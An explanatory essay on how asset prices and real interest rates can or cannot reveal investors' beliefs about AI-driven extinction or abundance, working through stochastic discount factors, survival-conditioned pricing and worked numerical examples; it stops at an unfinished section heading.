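# Asset prices as forecasts conditional on survival of the financial system

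## What an asset price says about the future

An asset is a claim to money at a later date. The price a buyer will pay today depends on what the buyer expects to happen before then, so economists often treat asset prices as forecasts. Since 2023, several economists have tried to infer from prices how soon AI will transform the economy and whether investors take seriously the possibility that it kills everyone. The second question is harder to answer from prices, because a claim is worth something only to a holder who is alive to collect the money and has some use for it. An asset price is therefore a forecast conditional on people and their financial system surviving until the payment date.

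In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what their makers intend, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists that figure with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, and the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". None of these numbers is small, but they do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is for extinction within a decade, while Amodei's has no deadline and is not specifically about extinction.

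Anthropic's share prospectus included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but investors still bought the shares. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering in history according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and the opening price put it on course for $2 trillion. The company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, according to the prospectus figure cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic would need about 190 years to bring in $1.5 trillion, so buyers were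 plainly paying for much larger profits they expect later.

The share price alone cannot show whether the buyers think the researchers are wrong. Some of them may think so, and in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), analysts say that investors look at the revenue opportunity rather than the end of civilisation.

The debate over AI and market forecasts began in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They argued that the prospect of such AI would raise long-term interest rates, whether people expected it to make them rich or to kill them. Because rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors had overlooked it. An academic version, *Transformative AI,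 existential risk, and asset pricing*, followed that November. Much of the argument since then has been about the *market-implied timeline*, meaning the distribution of AI arrival dates that an observer infers from prices.

### States, payoffs and the pricing equation

In finance theory, a *state* is one complete way the future could turn out by a given date, and an asset's *payoff* is what its holder receives in that state. The simplest bond pays a fixed sum on one date, and that sum is the same in every state where the borrower repays. A share gives its holder part ownership of a company and a right to part of its profits, so its payoff is large in states where the company thrives and may be nothing in states where it fails.

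To price either one, go through the states, multiply three numbers in each, and add up the results:

price today = sum over all states of (probability × SDF × payoff)

SDF stands for *stochastic discount factor*, the weight the market puts today on one unit of payoff in a given future state. It is "stochastic" because it varies from state to state. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the same equation more compactly as V = E[M × Y], where V is the price, M the SDF, Y the payoff and E the average over states. The equation holds as long as nobody can make a riskless profit out of nothing, a condition economists call the absence of arbitrage, so it needs no detailed theory of how investors behave.

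Take an invented economy with two possible states a year from now, and two assets that each pay 100 on average.

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SDF | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Payoff of the bond | 100 | 100 |
| Payoff of the share | 150 | 50 |

The bond costs (0.5 × 0.8 × 100) + (0.5 × 1.1 × 100) = 40 + 55 = 95. The share costs (0.5 × 0.8 × 150) + (0.5 × 1.1 × 50) = 60 + 27.5 = 87.5. Both have the same average payoff, but the share is cheaper because it pays more in the state where an extra unit is worth less.

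A unit is worth less in the boom because people are richer there. Economists call the value to a person of one more unit of consumption *marginal utility*, and it falls as the person gets richer. A hundred dollars matters more to someone who has just lost a job than to the same person after a raise. *Risk aversion*, written γ, measures how fast marginal utility falls. In the usual formula, marginal utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, so doubling consumption halves it if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Chow and colleagues use 1 in their baseline, while Andrews and Farboodi use 2 when they translate bond yields into growth expectations. The SDF in a state is marginal utility in that state divided by marginal utility today, reduced slightly for impatience. If γ is 2 and the reduction is 1%, the SDFs in the table correspond to consumption growing by about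 11% in the boom and shrinking by about 5% in the slump.

An observer who sees only prices cannot tell that these investors consider the slump and the boom equally likely. A contract that pays 1 in the slump and nothing in the boom costs 0.55, and one that pays 1 only in the boom costs 0.40. Dividing each price by their total, 0.95, gives what look like probabilities of 58% for the slump and 42% for the boom. Economists call these *risk-neutral probabilities*. They combine how likely investors think a state is with how much they value money in it, so anyone who reads the 58% as a belief will think investors are more pessimistic than they are.

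### Real interest rates and inflation-linked bonds

The SDF is easiest to infer from bond prices. The bond in the example pays 100 whatever happens, so its price per unit of payoff, 0.95, is the average SDF. A share price is harder to interpret because it can move when either the SDF or investors' profit expectations change. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds for this reason.

Someone who buys that bond for 95 and collects 100 earns about 5.3%. If the 100 is an amount of goods rather than dollars, 5.3% is the *real interest rate*, the return on lending after inflation. Ordinary government bonds pay in dollars, so their holders bear the risk that prices rise before they are paid. *TIPS* (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities) are US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a nearly direct measure of the real rate. On 16 November 2026 the ten-year real yield was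 2.92% and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.12%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The gap of 2.2 percentage points is roughly the inflation rate at which a buyer would do equally well with either bond.

The real interest rate sets the price of future consumption in terms of present consumption. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, reports a ten-year real rate of 2.95% for early December. At that rate, a basket of goods worth $100 at today's prices costs about $75 now for delivery in ten years. At the end of 2022, just before Chow and colleagues published their essay, the rate was 1.6%, and the same basket would have cost about $85. Chow and colleagues warn that yields on inflation-linked bonds are an imperfect measure, since buyers also want compensation for risk and for bonds that are hard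 to sell quickly. Small movements in these yields therefore deserve little weight.

### Why people read forecasts from markets

A price can serve as a forecast only if it reflects what people know. The *efficient market hypothesis* is the claim that the current price of a security already incorporates all public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on that information. Traders seeking a profit buy a share they think is too cheap, which raises its price until it is no longer a bargain. Chow and colleagues give two examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the firm responsible before any definitive information was public. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had jumped by 461% while those of producers of other candidate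 metals had hardly moved. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium, which was secret, and circulated a paper about it at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, whose leaders suppressed the paper.

Two memorable hits are weak evidence for a general rule, and the rule is hard to test. To show that a price is wrong, an economist needs a model of the right price, so a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong rather than the price. Eugene Fama described this "joint hypothesis problem" in 1970. Commenters under the 2023 essay disagreed about whether investors reacted too slowly to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, even though it was recent and well documented. The Dow Jones index began to crash on 20 February 2020. One commenter recalled discussing with housemates two weeks earlier what they would need if they had to stay indoors, and took this as proof that investors were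 slow. Another replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, which would make the timing reasonable.

A more basic objection from the same discussion is that traders may never have considered the question. "Market prices aren't mystical, they're aggregations of traders' cognition," one commenter wrote, adding that the traders who set interest rates probably have no figure for transformative AI in mind. Others replied that traders could make a lot of money by finding a probability that everyone else has neglected. That reply is strong for events a year or two away but weaker for events decades off, because few traders can wait that long for a bet to pay off. Another participant said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money.

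This dispute is about whether traders hold the relevant beliefs and act on them. Even if every trader did, and had thought hard about extinction, the payoffs would still be an obstacle.

### When a payoff counts

A payoff adds to an asset's price only if someone can collect it and it is worth something to that person.

Wall Street veteran Art Cashin learned the first condition in 1962, when he was 18. *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017) recounts how the Dow dropped near the close one day during the missile crisis, after a rumour that Russia had launched its rockets. Cashin tried to sell, failed, and ran to a bar to tell an older trader named Jack, who said that the right response to such news is to buy. If the rumour is false, prices recover and the buyer profits. If it is true, "the trade will never clear", because everyone is dead. Jack ignored the second case, however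 likely it was. His advice depends on everyone dying, since after a war with survivors some people would badly need money and some assets would still pay. The Dow's fall suggests that many sellers either feared a war with survivors or did not reason as Jack did.

The second condition fails at the opposite extreme. Andrews and Farboodi consider a "post-scarcity" economy in which AI lets everyone consume without limit. The shareholder is alive and receives the dividend, but already has all the consumption they can use. Their marginal utility of consumption is therefore zero, which makes the SDF zero.

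States of both kinds are *terminal states*, in which asset payoffs have no value to anyone because of extinction, the end of property or limitless abundance. (The term is unrelated to accountants' "terminal value", which means the profits beyond a forecast's last year.) In a *survival state*, people are alive, debtors and companies honour claims, and the payoff is worth having. The *extinction hazard*, δ, is the probability per year that a terminal state arrives, given that none has arrived yet. Despite its name, it also covers abundance and the end of property. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.6% probability of a terminal state within ten years, so Hubinger's odds imply an average hazard of a little over 1%.

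When a company fails, its shares pay nothing, but money keeps its value and investors can gain by holding something else. In a terminal state, the SDF itself is zero, so no asset is worth holding, whatever it pays. Textbook models usually assume that the SDF is positive in every state, because otherwise a trader could get a free claim on money in some state, which would be an arbitrage. Andrews and Farboodi relax this assumption for AI, because a claim on money after extinction is worthless even if it is free.

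A contract that pays out if an event happens can have a low price because traders think the event is unlikely, or its price can be low regardless of what they think. If a contract that pays $100 if a certain drug fails its trial trades at $2, traders probably expect the drug to succeed. But a contract that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to traders whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a million or one in two. The risk-neutral probability of extinction is zero in both cases, so the price carries no information about their beliefs.

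Anthropic's shares are a less extreme case because they pay in survival states, which become less likely as the chance of extinction rises. Suppose investors come to accept a 10% chance of extinction within ten years but don't change their view of what happens otherwise. The price of every payoff due in ten years then falls by 10%. The relative prices of these payoffs stay the same, though the change can still show up in interest rates. A 10% fall would also be hard to notice in the share price, which was 34% higher at the first trade than in the offering. An investor who agrees with Hubinger about the odds can pay $83 a share without contradiction if the profits in the other 90% of futures are large enough.

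## Why the probability of extinction drops out when two assets are compared

Extinction risk does not change the relative prices of payoffs due on the same date, provided investors keep the same view of the futures without extinction. Andrews and Farboodi give a short proof of this in the July 2026 version of their paper. The proof is sound, but with AI there are good reasons to think that condition fails.

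### How the survival probability cancels

Start from the pricing equation, V = E[M × Y], where V is the price, M the SDF and Y the payoff. Sort the possible states at the payment date into survival states, where M is above zero, and terminal states, where M is exactly zero. Write s for the probability of a survival state. The average over all states is then a weighted average of the averages in the two groups:

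V = s × E[M × Y | M > 0] + (1 − s) × E[M × Y | M = 0]

The vertical bar means "given that". In terminal states the zero wipes out every payoff, so the last term vanishes, however likely those states are and whatever the asset would have paid in them:

V = s × E[M × Y | M > 0]

Now take another asset, with payoff Y′ on the same date. Its price V′ has the same form and contains the same s, because humanity's chance of surviving until that date does not depend on which asset an investor happens to hold. Dividing one price by the other gives

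V / V′ = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

and s has gone. The ratio depends only on what investors believe about survival states, how much they value money there, and what the two assets pay.

The proof needs no formula for investors' utility, and it does not require a market in which people can insure against everything. When some risks have no market, several SDFs may fit the same prices, but Andrews and Farboodi point out that the argument works for any of them. They apply the result to ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS. If the ratio of the two prices moves on AI news, investors must have changed their minds about something other than the overall chance of a terminal state.

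### Why textbooks rule out a weight of zero

Andrews and Farboodi require only that the SDF, M, is never negative, whereas textbook models assume it is positive. The textbook assumption depends on people wanting money in every state. If M were zero in a state to which investors give a 10% chance, a contract that pays $1 million in that state would cost nothing, and unlimited demand would push up its price. After extinction nobody wants the money, so M can be zero. The weaker condition still rules out trades in which someone receives money today for accepting a claim that can never cost them anything.

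Modelling money as having zero value after extinction takes some care. In the usual formula for marginal utility, with γ at 2, a person reduced to a tenth of their former consumption values extra money 100 times as much, and this multiple grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A modeller who treats extinction as zero consumption and applies the formula literally will therefore conclude that money is most valuable after extinction.

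The slip appears in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026). Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper from an outline, then added a preface describing where they went wrong. The agents set consumption after extinction to zero, and Chen remarks that it is cleaner to treat it as undefined. The slip doesn't affect the paper's prices, because the agents also dropped extinction from the pricing equation. Andrews and Farboodi instead give their model a random date T, after which nobody's wellbeing depends on the assets they hold. The SDF follows the normal formula until T and is zero from then on, so the model doesn't need a value for consumption after extinction.

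### A bond and a share

In a hypothetical economy, people are as happy to receive a payoff later as today, so they don't discount for time. If humanity survives, the future is either a boom or normal.

| | Boom | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, given survival | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Marginal utility | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payoff of the bond | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff of the share | 4 | 1 |

The usual formula gives a marginal utility of 0.5 if γ is 1 and consumption doubles. If survival is certain, the bond costs (0.3 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.7 × 1 × 1) = 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.85, and the share costs (0.3 × 0.5 × 4) + (0.7 × 1 × 1) = 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. One share is therefore worth 1.53 bonds.

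Now suppose humanity survives with probability s, and extinction is equally likely in booms and in normal futures. The bond's price becomes 0.85s and the share's becomes 1.30s. If s is 0.95, the prices are about 0.81 and 1.24. If s is 0.5, they are 0.425 and 0.65. In both cases the share still trades for 1.53 bonds, so an observer who knows only this exchange rate cannot tell whether society puts its chance of survival at 95% or 50%.

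### When the boom is what kills people

In that example, extinction happens at random, independently of everything else in the economy. But people who worry about AI usually think that the systems capable of producing an enormous boom are the ones that might kill everyone.

Suppose that extinction occurs in half of the boom futures and in no others. The chance of a boom that people survive falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the chance of a normal future stays at 0.7. The bond now costs (0.15 × 0.5 × 1) + 0.70 = 0.775, and the share costs (0.15 × 0.5 × 4) + 0.70 = 1.00. The ratio of the share price to the bond price falls to 1.29.

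Extinction lowers the probability of survival to 0.85 in this example. This *scale effect* alone would cut every price by 15%, so it cancels in the ratio of the two prices. But extinction also changes the mix of surviving futures, with booms now making up 0.15 out of 0.85, or about 18%, instead of 30%. This *composition effect* does not cancel, because the two assets depend on booms to different degrees. The share got 46% of its original value from booms and the bond only 18%, so losing half of the booms lowers the share's price by 23% and the bond's by 9%.

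The ratio depends less on the size of the risk than on where the risk lies. In the next table, the total probability of extinction is 10% in every row except the first.

| Extinction | Bond | Share | Share ÷ bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.850 | 1.300 | 1.53 |
| 10%, equally likely in every future | 0.765 | 1.170 | 1.53 |
| 10%, only in booms | 0.800 | 1.100 | 1.38 |
| 10%, only in normal futures | 0.750 | 1.200 | 1.60 |

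The last row describes someone who thinks the main danger is a plague that only scientific advances made during an economic boom could stop. For that person, extinction risk raises the share's price relative to the bond's. So although fear of extinction lowers the prices of both risky and safe assets, it does not always lower the prices of risky assets relative to safe ones.

For AI, the case in which booms are dangerous seems the most relevant, and Andrews and Farboodi expect something like it. To get numbers from their bond data, they assume that the terminal date T is independent of how much AI raises growth, but they concede in a footnote that more effective AI would probably bring T closer. Their claim that changes in the price ratio are not caused by changes in the probability of a zero SDF needs a similar qualification. In the bond-and-share example, that probability rises from zero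 to 15% and the ratio falls from 1.53 to 1.29, although no payoff changes. The identity still holds, because the fatal booms change what people expect if they survive. But the added extinction risk caused the drop, so the diagnostic rules out only extinction risk that leaves the mix of surviving futures unchanged.

Chen's paper models the composition effect with a small yearly chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. Most of the gain goes to people who own private stakes in AI companies. The typical household's share of consumption halves, which leaves it 25% poorer. Publicly traded AI stocks do well in this event, so households buy them as partial insurance and drive up their price. In the model, a fraction of singularities can also cause extinction, because Chen adopts the economist Charles Jones's premise that AI is most dangerous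 when it is powerful enough to produce enormous growth.

With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI stocks in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times, a ratio of 2.0. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, and the ratio to 1.7. The annual chance of extinction is then only 0.2%, but it lowers the price of AI stocks by 23% because so much of their value comes from the years in which the danger arises. With a 0.1% annual chance of a singularity, the ratio is 1.1 with or without the extinction risk, because AI stocks then have little insurance value to lose.

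These numbers depend on the model's assumed parameters and are not estimates of what investors believe. Part of the narrowing comes from timing, because the stocks pay dividends forever and extinction removes more of the value of an asset whose payoffs come later. But the direction is the same as in the bond-and-share example, even though Chen's households value money more after a singularity rather than less, because AI stocks get more of their value than other stocks do from the futures where people may die.

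The distinction also clarifies an argument in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. The essay gives four reasons for ignoring stock prices. The most important is that AI companies can earn high profits only if their systems do what people want, since otherwise stocks "along with everything else" become worthless. If that were the only effect, it would cancel in any comparison between a stock and a bond, because both would lose the same share of their value. The serious problem is that AI companies expect their largest profits in the same futures that carry the risk, so the risk removes a larger share of their value than of a bond's.

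### A fatal boom looks like an unlikely one

An observer who sees the ratio fall from 1.53 to 1.29 may reasonably conclude that investors have become less optimistic about AI. Suppose that nobody fears extinction at all, but investors think the chance of a boom is 18% instead of 30%. The bond then costs 0.91 and the share 1.18, and the ratio is again 1.29. Investors who think a boom is likely but often fatal produce the same relative prices as investors who think it is safe but improbable. (When people infer arrival dates from prices, this confusion makes AI look further away than investors believe.)

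The two cases do differ in the level of prices, which is 15% lower when half of the booms are fatal. In the invented economy, an observer could infer the risk of extinction from that gap because there is no discounting for time. In a real economy, people usually prefer to have things sooner. If the payoffs are ten years away, impatience of about 1.6% a year also lowers prices by 15%, so the observer would need to know how impatient people are before inferring anything about extinction from the price level.

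A lower expected payoff in the boom could also explain the ratio. It would be 1.29 if investors still gave the boom a 30% chance, with no risk of death, but expected the share to pay about 2.65 in it instead of 4. They might expect less if they thought competition would hold down AI companies' profits.

Adding more assets would not reveal the chance of survival. For each kind of future, every price contains the same product of the probability that it begins, the chance that people survive it, and the value of money to those who do. With enough assets, an observer could work out this product exactly for every kind of future, but no amount of price data would split it into its three parts. The chance of survival has to come from another source, such as asking people.

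### Why paradise and extinction have the same price

Because marginal utility is part of that product, greater wealth in a boom can have the same effect on prices as a risk of extinction. In the economy where survival is certain and a boom has probability 0.3, suppose people in the boom are four times as rich as today instead of twice as rich. With γ at 1, their marginal utility is 0.25. If the payoffs stay the same, the bond costs (0.3 × 0.25 × 1) + 0.70 = 0.775 and the share costs (0.3 × 0.25 × 4) + 0.70 = 1.00. This time the price levels match too, since both prices are exactly what they were when people in the boom were twice as rich and half of the booms killed everyone.

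As people become richer still, their marginal utility in the boom approaches zero, and both prices approach 0.70, the price each would have if every boom were fatal. In the limit, the share costs the same as the bond even though it pays four times as much in a boom, because buyers have no use for the extra money.

Andrews and Farboodi reach the same conclusion with their date T. In their model, life after T can be anything from wonderful to nonexistent, as long as nobody's asset holdings affect it. Investors choose assets for the difference the payoff will make to them. The payoff makes no difference to them after T, so the quality of life then does not affect asset prices. An investor who expects paradise in 2040 and one who expects extinction in 2040 would pay the same for every bond and share if they had the same beliefs about the years before.

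*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains the intuition in terms of saving. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save, because nobody will be around to spend the money. Someone who expects to be "wildly rich" next year has no reason either, and might as well spend while still comparatively poor.

The equivalence is exact only if abundance is limitless. Suppose consumption rises a thousandfold and a share's payoff rises with it. If γ is 1, each unit of payoff is worth a thousandth as much but there are a thousand times as many, so this future adds as much to the share's price as an equally likely one where consumption doesn't change. It adds almost nothing to the price of a bond with a fixed payoff. If γ is 2, each unit is worth a millionth as much, so the share's whole payoff is worth a thousandth as much and also adds almost nothing. A future of great but finite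 wealth can therefore add almost nothing to bond prices and still contribute to share prices, whereas extinction contributes to neither.

The abundance must also reach the people who buy assets. Total consumption rises by half in Chen's singularity, but a household that has become 25% poorer values an extra unit of consumption about three times as much as before (γ is 4 in that model). Money would also keep some value in a world where AI makes most things free but people still compete for land by the sea. Such a world is therefore a survival state, and asset payoffs in it affect prices.

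### Defaults, liquidity and dates

Even when the risk of extinction does not change the relative probabilities of the futures in which the financial system survives, a few practical conditions must hold for the ratio of two prices to reflect only beliefs about those futures.

The comparison requires that holders of both assets be able to collect in the same states. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) treats default on government bills and the loss of shareholders' property as separate risks, and there are historical examples of both. The Bolshevik government repudiated Russia's bonds in 1918. During the German hyperinflation, the market value of Daimler Motors fell to the equivalent of 327 cars, and one proposed explanation is that investors feared communists would take their shares. People survived these disasters and still had plenty of use for money.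 The identity still holds in such cases, but the ratio also reflects beliefs about which promises will be kept.

For this reason it matters whether a model represents the end of the world as a default or as a zero SDF. Barro represents it as a default, remarking that defaults on bills would be highly probable after a nuclear war, especially one that ended the world. His model also assumes that shareholders never lose their property, so taken literally it implies that bills would fail at the end of the world while shares went on paying, which would shift the ratio of their prices. Barro notes this gap in a footnote. A zero SDF avoids the problem because it makes both payoffs worthless together.

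The probability of survival also cancels only if the same investors price both assets. Andrews and Farboodi discuss research in which different households set the prices of safe and risky assets. Suppose the bond's only buyers put their chance of survival at 80%, the share's only buyers put theirs at 95%, and neither group can trade the other's asset. The bond costs 0.68 and the share costs 1.235. Their ratio is 1.82, and the survival probabilities don't cancel in it because they differ.

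Liquidity, the ease of selling an asset quickly without accepting a worse price, also has to stay constant. If buyers want 2% off a bond because it has become harder to resell, every price ratio involving that bond moves by about 2%, even if nobody's expectations about the future have changed. This is most likely to happen when people seek cash after alarming news, which is also when observers most want to know what those people expect.

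Finally, the probability of extinction cancels only if both assets pay off on the same date. With an extinction hazard of 1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 74% chance of lasting thirty. This lowers the price of a dividend due in thirty years by 18% relative to one due in ten, even if the hazard is the same in booms and in normal times. A share is a claim on dividends in many years, so the hazard reduces the value of a company whose profits lie far ahead by more than that of a company that pays out now. The price ratio between two companies, or between a company and a ten-year bond, therefore still depends partly on extinction risk.

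The gap in dates is widest when a future payoff is compared with something to enjoy today. In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea*, the old trader Jack could ignore the chance of nuclear war because he was comparing shares with cash kept until tomorrow, and both would be worthless if nobody survived. But the drink he made Cashin buy him before explaining this was worth having that evening whether or not anyone lived until morning, so its value relative to tomorrow's money did depend on the chance of war.

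## How the risk of extinction can still raise interest rates

Someone with $75 to spare can buy an inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in ten years, or spend the $75 on a weekend away now. The risk of extinction over those ten years counts only against the bond. If people come to think extinction more likely and change none of their other expectations, bonds must get cheaper before people will give up weekends away to hold them. A bond that costs less and still pays $100 has a higher yield, so fear of extinction raises interest rates.

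### The survival-adjusted yield

Andrews and Farboodi work out the effect in an appendix. They treat everyone in the economy as a single household, a simplification that is exact if people can insure one another against all their individual risks. The household multiplies the value of a payoff by a factor β for each year of delay, so if β is 0.99, a payoff counts about 1% less each year. As before, asset holdings stop mattering after an unknown date T.

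Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in h years. Let s be the probability that T has not passed by then, and let m be the average ratio of marginal utility then to marginal utility today, counting only survival states. The bond costs

price = β^h × s × m

If people are perfectly patient and expect their consumption to stay flat, β and m are both 1 and the price is simply s. The yield y is the annual return that turns the price into 1 over h years, which gives

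1 + y = 1 / (β × s^(1/h) × m^(1/h))

The yield is therefore higher when people are impatient, doubt they will survive, or expect to be so rich that extra consumption will matter little to them.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If the extinction hazard is δ every year, s is (1 − δ)^h, and the risk of extinction adds roughly δ to the yield. Steady consumption growth of g adds about γg, and uncertainty about growth takes something off. With r for the real interest rate, ρ for impatience (1% a year when β is 0.99) and v for the variance of annual growth,

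r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

The uncertainty term is negative because marginal utility rises more in a bad year than it falls in an equally good one. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%. Marginal utility falls to 0.69 times today's level in the good case and rises to 1.56 times in the bad one. The average is 1.13, so people will pay 13% more for a safe bond than if they were sure consumption would stay flat. Economists call this motive *precautionary saving*. The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of growth in other years. Andrews and Farboodi instead let people be unsure about the long-run growth rate, and the deduction then increases with the bond's maturity because an error in the growth rate compounds over time.

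The next table shows how many percentage points a year the risk of extinction adds to a bond's yield, with continuous compounding.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

The risk of extinction raises the interest rate on a loan only if extinction could come before the loan is repaid. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the host asked Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, whether the eventual cold death of the universe ought to mean very high interest rates. Halperin answered that it would, but only on loans that last that long. Likewise, an investor who sees a 10% chance of extinction between 2037 and 2046, and none earlier, would demand the usual yield on a ten-year bond bought today,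 but about half a percentage point more per year on a twenty-year bond.

### Why fast growth has the same effect

Chow and colleagues based their argument on the growth and extinction terms together. Their benchmark ignores uncertainty and sets γ at 1 and impatience at 1% a year. The real interest rate is then 2% if consumption per person grows at 1%, and 31% if it grows at 30%, their threshold for transformative AI that does what people want. (With γ at 2, the rate at 30% growth would be 61%.) If everyone knew that 30% growth would begin in twenty years, the thirty-year rate today would be about 11.7%, the average of twenty years at 2% and ten at 31%. When Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center interview in March 2026, the thirty-year rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range.

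But nobody is certain of 30% growth, and the effect shrinks quickly when people think such growth is only possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it starts immediately and a 90% chance that growth stays at 1%. A ten-year bond is worth about 0.82 if growth stays at 1% and 0.045 if it jumps to 30%, so the bond costs 0.741 and yields 3.0%. If there is instead a 10% chance of extinction, the bond costs 0.737 and yields 3.05%. Either belief adds about one percentage point to the ordinary rate of 2%, and the 0.05-point difference between them is too small for any observer to tell which belief people hold.

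In the 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues define δ as the probability of death but use it in their equation as the probability of survival. Read literally, the equation implies that a 1% annual chance of death would produce an interest rate of about 10,000%, even without growth. The factor should be 1 − δ, but the error doesn't affect their argument.

Economists can check the growth half of the argument against past data. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations, using surveys from 89 countries. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds where available, and otherwise subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average across their estimates, which ranged from about 0.2 to 1. According to Andrews and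 Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds that medium-term real rates are higher where expected growth is higher, and also where growth later turns out higher.

Earlier researchers had found a weak or even negative relationship between expected growth and real interest rates. Many of them used short-term rates, which can obscure the relationship because a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation temporarily slows the economy. The new evidence seems better suited to a question about decades. Still, changes in expected growth explain no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates in any of the 2023 regressions, and the average response is about half of what the benchmark assumes. Noisy data may account for part of that shortfall. A response of 0.53 would mean that a jump to 30% growth raises rates by about 15 percentage points rather than 29. That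 would still be a very noticeable increase, but the estimate deserves little trust because it extrapolates from ordinary differences between countries to growth that no country has ever had.

### One yield and several unknowns

A real yield of 3% gives one equation with at least four unknowns. Each row of the next table describes investors who would accept that yield if γ is 2. All figures are percentages per year.

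| Investors | Impatience | Extinction hazard | Expected growth (and what it adds) | Deduction for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 0 | 1.0 (adds 2) | 0 |
| Afraid | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (adds 1) | 0 |
| Hopeful but unsure | 1 | 0 | 2.0 (adds 4) | 2 |
| Patient, hopeful and afraid | 0 | 1 | 1.5 (adds 3) | 1 |

When γ is 2, one percentage point of extinction hazard raises interest rates as much as half a point of growth. Andrews and Farboodi therefore translate the average fall in yields around an AI model release as either 0.049 points less annual growth or 0.098 points less hazard. If γ is 1, a point of hazard has the same effect as a full point of growth. If rates respond to growth as weakly as in the 2023 regressions, it has the same effect as nearly two points of growth.

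Comparing bonds of different maturities helps a little. When people are unsure about the long-run growth rate, the uncertainty term grows with maturity and the others don't, so Andrews and Farboodi can separate it out. The comparison doesn't separate growth from hazard. An observer could subtract survey estimates of expected growth, but would then have to know people's impatience to within a fraction of a percentage point to detect a hazard of 1%.

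Changes in rates look more promising than levels, since impatience probably changes slowly. But in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) show that even a large change is hard to interpret. They study the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it for the United States have risen by about one point since 2020. Rates would rise by almost exactly that much if savers who had never worried about extinction came to accept a 10% chance of it within ten years. But nothing connects the rise to extinction, and the estimates fell in the days around AI news. News about government budgets accounts for perhaps a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve for none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. If economists can't explain a one-point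 rise in real rates, they could easily fail to notice a rise of the same size caused by fear of extinction.

Treasury yields also depend on things the formula leaves out, such as the risk that the government won't pay in full. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* points out that when the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more in taxes and spends only a little more. Good news about AI could therefore make Treasury bonds safer and lower their yields, even while raising the return people want on a perfectly safe loan. Large-scale borrowing by AI companies, by contrast, probably raises rates whatever people believe about the risk of extinction. Halperin mentions, for example, a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had just issued to build data centres.

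In some models, a high interest rate would be a warning of extinction rather than a sign of a safe boom. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that lifts all consumption equally leaves marginal utility unchanged, and nobody has a reason to save less. The same can happen if AI keeps producing new things that people want to buy, so that an extra dollar stays as useful as ever. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the prospect of a safe boom would not change interest rates, while the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

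Although the pure cases are extreme, most people care somewhat about their relative position, and AI will surely create some new goods. Explaining a given rise in rates by growth therefore requires more growth than the simple formula implies, while the extinction hazard needed to explain the same rise is unchanged.

### Do people who expect extinction save less?

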